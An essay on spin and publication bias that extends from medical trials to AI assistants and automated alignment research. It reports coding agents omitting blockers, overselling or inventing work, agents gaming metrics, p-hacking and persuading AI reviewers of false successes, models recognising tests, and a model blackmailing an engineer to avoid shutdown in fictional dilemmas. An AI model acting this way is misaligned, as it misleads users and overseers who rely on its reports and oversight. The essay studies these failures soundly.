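In *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes*, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) developed the usual method for classifying spin and applied it to 72 published trials. They found spin in 68% of the abstracts and 61% of the main texts, according to *“Spin” in wound care research*.

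Spin appears even in leading journals. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* covers 59 trials with non-significant main outcomes, published in the field's five highest-impact journals in 2019 and 2020. It found spin in 53% of them and no association with who had funded the trial. A sample of 59 could easily miss a moderate association, but evidently many authors spin their results without a company paying them to.

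Trial registration may reduce spin a little, but it does not eliminate it. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found spin in 52% of registered acupuncture trials with non-significant main outcomes and 65% of unregistered ones. With only 78 trials, the difference could be due to chance.

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested how spin in reports of cancer trials affects readers in a randomised experiment, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They took 30 abstracts that spun a non-significant result and rewrote each one without the spin. Half of 300 clinicians read an original abstract, and the other half read a rewritten one. Those who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 than those who read one without (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

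The effect is modest, and the interval only just excludes zero. The clinicians also rated the spun trials as less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed a problem. But they were more interested in reading the full article, which gives authors a reason to use spin even if it misleads nobody about the treatment.

### Good writing as a clue

Reviewers have long treated careful writing as a rough sign of careful research. Suppose half of all submissions are sound, and 80% of the sound ones are well written, compared with 40% of the weak ones. A well-written paper is then 67% likely to be sound. If assistants raise both figures to 95%, that probability falls to 50%, and reviewers can no longer use the quality of the writing to judge whether a paper is sound.

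In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Science, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues found signs of this in about two million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024. They used the wording of abstracts to estimate which researchers had begun writing with language models. After adopting the models, these researchers posted about a third more papers in a repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more in repositories for biology and social science.

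Papers with more complex language were more likely to be published in a journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI writing, but less likely if they did. A reviewer who still trusted complex prose would therefore tend to favour the wrong AI-assisted papers.

These results have some weaknesses. Complex language is not the same as clear language, and a detector based on wording will miss authors who edit heavily. Publication is also an awkward measure of quality, because a sound null result that its author never submits would count as a failure. Authors who adopted the models early may also differ from others in ways unrelated to writing.

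Losing prose quality as a clue to research quality does not in itself favour positive results, because an assistant can polish a null result just as well. The clue was also unfair to some researchers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest gains in output among authors who were probably not native English speakers, and reviewers may have undervalued good results from some of them because of the prose.

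The effect on publication bias depends on what reviewers use instead of fluent writing to judge papers. Null results will be accepted less often if reviewers rely more on whether the finding is striking, but could be accepted more often than before if reviewers ask for the registered plan and working code.

### Overgeneralised summaries

An assistant can also add spin when its user asks only for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the original study supported, such as "tutoring raises attendance" instead of "tutoring raised attendance in these 40 schools".

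DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones written by people, and found that the models had nearly five times the odds of overgeneralising. That means less than five times the frequency. If people overgeneralised in 10% of summaries, the models would do so in about 35%, and if people did so in 40%, the models would in about 76%.

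The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not apply to the assistants of late 2026. But the newer models in the study performed worse than the older ones, so progress since then has not necessarily solved the problem.

Overgeneralising exaggerates a finding but does not necessarily make it more positive. A model that drops the limits from a null result will turn "we found no clear effect in these schools" into "tutoring does not raise attendance", which is as unjustified as overgeneralising a positive result. But when a literature has few null results, most of the findings the model exaggerates will be positive, so readers of its summaries will see a set of claims that is both too positive and too broad.

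The cause is harder to establish. Evaluators may prefer short, confident summaries, and approval training would then teach models to drop qualifications. But magazines and press releases also drop them, so a model could have learned the habit by imitation. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is. If that reduces overgeneralising, some of it comes from chance wording rather than a consistent tendency.

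### A file drawer inside one report

The file drawer problem can also occur within a single report, when its author leaves out some of what they tried or ran into. Journal readers know that other studies might exist, but someone who reads an assistant's report of a finished task has less reason to suspect that part of the task failed.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

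OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the name "Blocker Deception". The name suggests intent, but the omission matters to the reader even if it was unintentional. Suppose an agent has to analyse five years of attendance records but can't open the file for one year. If it analyses the other four and reports "the attendance data show no effect", every number in the report may be right, but the user won't know that a year of data is missing.

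The added instructions to report obstacles helped, so in many cases the models were able to notice and describe the missing file but did not mention it by default. By contrast, asking for accuracy did not stop most of Peters and Chin-Yee's models from overgeneralising. The models and tasks were different, but one plausible reason is that "mention anything that blocked you" identifies a particular sentence to write, whereas "be accurate" does not.

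Tests like OpenAI's may also make models look more candid than they are. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays another OpenAI finding, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If it reports obstacles more carefully when it recognises a test, it will omit more of them in ordinary use than the tests show.

Records of ordinary use avoid this problem. In 2026, researchers examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for "overselling", which they defined as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supported. Like the medical definition of spin, this definition does not require intent to mislead. It covers claims of success that leave out errors and claims of checks or other work that the agent never did.

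An AI judge assessed each session against detailed written criteria, and a second model argued against every instance the judge had marked as severe, meaning that it had serious consequences or was especially blatant. Severe instances appeared in 1.8% of the sessions in the public part of the data.

One of the worst cases involved an agent that was supposed to interview its user about how a product should work. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions came back with empty answers. The agent wrote down a specific choice for each question and saved the choices in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user later asked where the answers had come from.

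A milder case looks more like the spin in medical abstracts. An agent had properly tested several parts of a website and listed them for the user under the heading "Verified working". The agent also listed a link on a page it couldn't see because it wasn't logged in. The link probably worked, since the agent had written the code for it, but the agent had included an inference in a list of checked facts.

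A 1.8% rate per session can add up to a large risk over a whole project. If a research project used 50 sessions and each had an independent 1.8% chance of a severe case, the chance of at least one would be about 60%. The 1.8% figure leaves out milder cases, although the AI judge may also have flagged some sessions wrongly. There is also no human baseline for comparison, and human programmers sometimes say a feature is finished when it isn't.

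### A different kind of positive result

These omissions make an agent's own work look complete, whereas spin in a trial report usually makes the treatment look effective. An agent might oversell its work without spinning the result, for example by reporting candidly that tutoring had no detectable effect but failing to mention that it lost a third of the pupils when it merged two datasets.

Hidden failures of this kind can bias findings in either direction. Losing pupils at random makes the estimate less precise, so a real effect is more likely to look like a null result. If most of the lost pupils had changed schools, they may also have had poor attendance, and the scheme could look better or worse than it is, depending on which group lost more of them.

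An agent can also mistake the effects of its own error for a finding. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's real work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. It allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

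Inattention is enough to explain this mistake, as it seemed to be for many of the agents that ignored evidence in Ríos-García and colleagues' study. Good prose would still make the finding look more carefully thought out than it was.

Epoch AI's next round suggests that newer models still have such problems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, they relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. An assistant with this weakness may leave the main result out of an abstract because it has not recognised its importance.

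### Assistants as editors

There is a good case that assistants could reduce spin overall. A tired author has to remember to state a study's limits, whereas an assistant can be reminded every time. An assistant can also rewrite an abstract ten times without complaint, and it has no pride in an interpretation of the results, as an author might after presenting it at conferences for three years.

A model's lack of pride may help less than it seems to. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, possibly because a model that overlooks a flaw when writing will probably overlook it again when judging. An author who can't see what is wrong with a draft is hard to correct, even without pride. If a model of this kind also judges reports during training, it will reward the habits it already has.

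In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 language models. The models could generally identify spin in medical abstracts when asked, and suitable prompts reduced its influence on their answers. Without such prompts, all 22 were more susceptible to spin than human readers. They also carried it over into the plain-language summaries they wrote.

An assistant that can detect spin may therefore still repeat it. A doctor who asks for a summary of a trial has not asked whether the abstract is misleading, and may get a fluent version of the authors' spin. The software around the assistant could easily remedy this by adding that question to every request for a summary.

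A journal could also have an assistant check each abstract against the registered plan and the results tables, much as an auditor could check an AI analyst's verdict. The assistant would need the whole article, because the reviewers in the dental review mostly had to work out the main outcome from the sample-size calculation or from elsewhere in the article.

False alarms would be less of a problem than in a search for p-hacking, because spin is common. Suppose 60% of abstracts reporting a non-significant main outcome contain spin, and a checker catches 70% of those while wrongly flagging 27% of the others. About 80% of the abstracts it flags will contain spin. Authors could also resolve a flag by rewriting a sentence, which is much easier than redoing an analysis.

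They could use the same checker to find wording that passes it, but there is much less room for this if the abstract must state the main outcome and its interval first. For example, an opening such as "Attendance did not differ clearly between the groups (0.4 points, −0.6 to 1.4)" is difficult to spin, whatever follows it.

### Approval or skill

Fluent writing and approval training are easy to confuse as causes of spin. Fluency makes any claim more persuasive, whether it is a sound null result or an invented success, but it gives an assistant no reason to prefer one to the other. Approval training can make an assistant prefer the more appealing one, because a report's appeal contributes to its rating.

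The effects of fluent writing and approval training are not fully separable, since approval training also teaches persuasion, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Either could explain why newer models tend to overgeneralise, because these models usually write better and are more heavily trained.

Lack of skill is a less plausible explanation for the omitted obstacles, since the Codex instructions were enough to make the omissions much rarer. Ratings that favour reports of smooth success would explain the omissions, but so would imitation of human status updates, and OpenAI's results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

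Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even where this differs from what the user intended. Mowshowitz also reports that most user feedback has been negative. If that is right, the model may have learned to please its graders better than its customers. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement of how the model was trained.

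We can't infer how much a model spins from its general ability either. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but Hong's graders gave them average scores of 65% and 82% respectively on real work. The graders' scores cover many skills besides candour, so they can't show which model spins more. But they show that two models of similar measured ability can differ a good deal in how reliable their work is.

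An experiment like Boutron and colleagues' could measure how much fluency contributes. Researchers would write up each null result in four versions (plain or fluent, with or without spin) and ask readers how beneficial the treatment seems. Suppose the average ratings were as follows.

| | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain writing | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Fluent writing | 3.1 | 4.6 |

Spin would then add 0.7 points in plain writing and 1.5 in fluent writing. Fluency would barely inflate the ratings of honest reports but would roughly double the effect of spin. If fluency instead raised ratings equally for honest and spun reports, it would make every treatment look better, and even an assistant that never spun a result would need monitoring.

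## Alignment research, where errors are slow to surface

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, for example by training a model not to deceive its users or by testing whether it does. Capabilities research aims to make the systems better at their tasks. AI agents now do some of both. A bias towards pleasing results is more dangerous in alignment research, because a reassuring report could lead a developer to release an unsafe model, and an error in that report could go unnoticed for a long time.

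### Why safety claims are harder to check

If an agent reports an algorithm that trains models 20% faster, other people will run it and soon find out whether it does. In most sciences AI makes ideas easy to produce while testing stays slow, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), but computers can check code and many mathematical proofs. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast, calling AI research and development "pretty verifiable".

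It can take much longer to discover that a model is unsafe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests and simulated dilemmas, and have to judge what the results imply about real use. The paper calls a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success, like proving a theorem, and "fuzzy" if experts could reasonably disagree about the answer. Alignment research depends on fuzzy tasks more than capabilities research does.

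Evaluators' judgement therefore matters more in alignment research. Approval training is also least reliable there, because evaluators can see less of a report's quality and errors may surface long after they have rated it.

But some alignment work has quick tests. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that much alignment work looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that when a person can tell from a transcript whether the model misbehaved, researchers can try a fix and check again. They can quickly measure whether a model gives in to known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training), drops a correct answer when a user objects, or obeys instructions hidden in a web page.

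But these tests answer narrow questions, and reaching the broader conclusion still takes judgement. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. The score seemed excellent until researchers found that the model was recognising the tests.

### Four research ideas and one paper

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested how far AI agents could take a research idea with little human help. They built six agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose ideas, form hypotheses, plan experiments, evaluate the output, decide on revisions and outline papers. Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. The team started from more than 135 published papers and chose four ideas, using AI reviewers and advice from some of those papers' authors.

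| Topic | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between AI agents | The agent wrote skeleton code and kept returning to an outdated software library | Failed during the experiment |
| Planning under uncertainty | Training ran too slowly, so the agent replaced the proposed method with a simpler one | Failed at evaluation |
| Learning to predict an environment | An error in reproducing the standard method led to one simplification after another | Failed at evaluation |
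| AI safety | The proposed method did not work, so the agents studied why | Published |

The safety idea survived partly because it was the easiest to carry out. It needed only data analysis, not model training, so the agents could recover from their mistakes. When the method failed, they changed the research question from whether it worked to why it didn't, and wrote up a negative result. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper as one of 48 from 254 valid submissions.

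Three AIs and one human reviewed the paper. One AI gave it a strong accept, and the other three reviewers gave it a borderline accept. They praised the careful negative result, but the human and one of the AIs also wanted the paper to offer an alternative that worked. An author who learned from those reviews would have some reason to prefer a positive result next time.

Trehan and Chopra list six recurring problems:

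- The agents fell back on outdated tools and habits from their training data, even when told not to.
- They simplified a method when it became difficult to implement.
- They lost track of earlier decisions during long tasks.
- They announced success when an experiment had plainly failed.
- They lacked the practical knowledge that experts in a field take for granted.
- They missed basic flaws in experimental design, such as running an experiment only once.

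The false announcements of success are the closest to publication bias. According to Trehan and Chopra's shorter account, the agents reported "successful hypothesis validation" for results such as an error of exactly zero, which usually means that the test is broken. In their drafts, they called the work the first of its kind whatever the results were, and the humans had to do a round of editing to tone down the claims.

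Part of the cause was that the agent evaluating each experiment relied on summaries written by the agent that had run it, not on the raw logs, so the optimism passed from one to the next. Trehan and Chopra also suspect approval training, but they did not test this. Imitation of published papers, which often advertise their own novelty, would explain the inflated drafts equally well. The project covered only four ideas and used models from 2025, so it can't show how common any of these problems are now.

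The agents caught some failures themselves. In the planning project, the evaluating agent noticed that the method no longer matched its name and recommended disclosing the change. But the conference paper covers only the safety idea. Readers know about the other three attempts and the inflated drafts because two humans wrote a separate report on the whole project. They had set out to learn what agents could do, so the failures were among their main findings. A researcher who wanted only a safety paper would have had little reason to mention them.

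### Training on something like the test

Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this. Their first attempt used about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of dilemma only from 22% to 15%.

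They then improved the examples so that the AI explained its ethical reasons, which cut the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

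Some invented numbers show how misleading the test score could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of difficult situations of every kind, and training reduces this to 0.1% in situations that resemble the test. If only a tenth of the difficult situations in real use resemble it, the overall rate falls to

$$0.1 \times 0.1\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 1.81\%$$

The test would show a 95% reduction, while the real reduction would be less than 10%.

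Now suppose an assistant had done this work, and its training had rewarded reports that pleased their readers.

| Finding | In the pleasing report | What would expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to about 1% | In the first sentence, with a graph | Nothing, since it is true |
| The training examples closely resembled the test | Described as "relevant scenarios" | Reading the training data |
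| The first set of examples barely helped | Left out | The trace log |
| Separate audits did not improve | Left out | The trace log, or an audit run by someone else |

Every sentence in such a report could be accurate. The assistant might also never run the separate audits, in which case the trace log would contain no results from them. A safety report therefore needs tests chosen by someone other than its author, as in the random audits proposed for economics papers.

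Kutasov and colleagues disclosed the problem, which was easier because they also had a success to report. Their successful method trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. It matched the disappointing method on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and it did better on the audits. The comparison made the successful method look more impressive. An assistant with only the disappointing method to report would have more to lose by mentioning the audits.

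The project also produced a little evidence about how well approval indicates quality. Kutasov and colleagues selected training examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for approval training. This worked even worse than their first attempt, which only removed examples of bad behaviour. They think the reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in these situations.

Even the more successful methods may not work everywhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour, and that the improvement lasted through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from related experiments, in which documents meant to make a model more or less aligned were added partway through its training. The harmful effects of the misaligned documents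 tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and neither kind of document made much difference on more realistic tests. The studies used different documents and models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But an assistant that summarised only the positive study would give developers too much confidence in the method.

### Two trials of automated alignment research

Anthropic researchers published two large trials in 2026 of AI agents doing alignment research with numerical targets. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising an AI that is smarter than they are. The metric was the "performance gap recovered":

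$$\frac{\text{strong model's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct answers, then a strong model that reaches 75% with the weak teacher has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, because they had far more working time and the people who set the human baseline were also testing the agents. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 probably comes from fitting the test.

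Results on new tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it improved the score by only half a point, well within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the original task. The null result is therefore weaker evidence about the best method than the summary suggests.

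The agents gamed the metric in several ways no researcher had predicted. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some retrained a model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best, which is much like p-hacking, and some used the scoring system to work out hidden answers. The team disqualified the entries it caught.

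In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy. For each kind, they measured how much a method closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would score 0%, compared with 60% under an ordinary average. This discouraged the agents from improving one benchmark at the expense of the rest.

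The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The top-scoring method for each behaviour also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Results from separate audits in simulated conversations improved in almost every case. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which fits Kutasov and colleagues' experience.

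The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had proposed any. But the humans got one attempt each, while the agents' score was the highest of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and differed only through measurement noise, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors above their true score on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

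They also guarded against exaggeration. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results and could not change the description afterwards. One monitor compared the description with the code, and a second searched the record of every attempt for cheating. The second monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 also confirmed the suspected cases and might share the agents' blind spots.

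The paper's wording seems to have become more cautious. An apparently earlier version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The other version drops "reliably" from the title, limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and adds to the abstract that the human ideas were "one-shot". The main results are the same in both, so this is an example of humans reducing spin without new data.

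Chen and colleagues then tried a setting closer to real development, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version. This time the agent optimised the audit score directly, so the audit was no longer an independent check. The team did reject methods that made the model better at recognising tests, which removes one source of error in the score.

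### Convincing errors or more checking

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation could produce safety reports that are persuasive but badly wrong, even if no agent intends harm. Approval training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested.

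Errors in different reports may also have a common cause, because copies of one model share the same training. Suppose a developer initially thinks a model is 50% likely to be safe. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each of which is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. If the studies are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of safety rises to 99.9%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption and would fail together, they count as one study, and the probability is only 67%. A developer who mistook them for independent studies would be far too confident, even if all ten reports were honest.

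Human research has the same weaknesses to some degree. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's AI errors are fairly easy to catch, and they worry mainly about harder work in the future. But they also cite some current warning signs from developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of the tasks by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

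The opposing view is that agents can also check research on a scale that people can't. No human team would have read the full record of 1,601 experiments in the August trial. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers, so a developer could afford to have agents repeat every safety test with new scenarios. Wen, Qiu and colleagues add that their agents log every failed idea by default, so the logs could help fill the searchable databases of null results that Chauhan proposes.

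However, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents whose write-ups convinced AI reviewers that the agents had achieved things they had not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. These are one researcher's observations, not measured rates, but they suggest that whoever writes a report should not choose or brief its reviewer.

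Both views are probably right about different tasks. Large-scale checking works well when a reviewer can compare a claim with something the author could not alter, such as the code that ran or a hidden benchmark. It helps much less in judging whether honestly reported test results mean that a new model is safe, because another agent reading the same results may make the same mistake.

To help measure the danger, Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The experiment would be more informative if it also included errors produced by approval training alone, since an agent told to hide mistakes may do so differently from one that has only learned which mistakes reviewers overlook.
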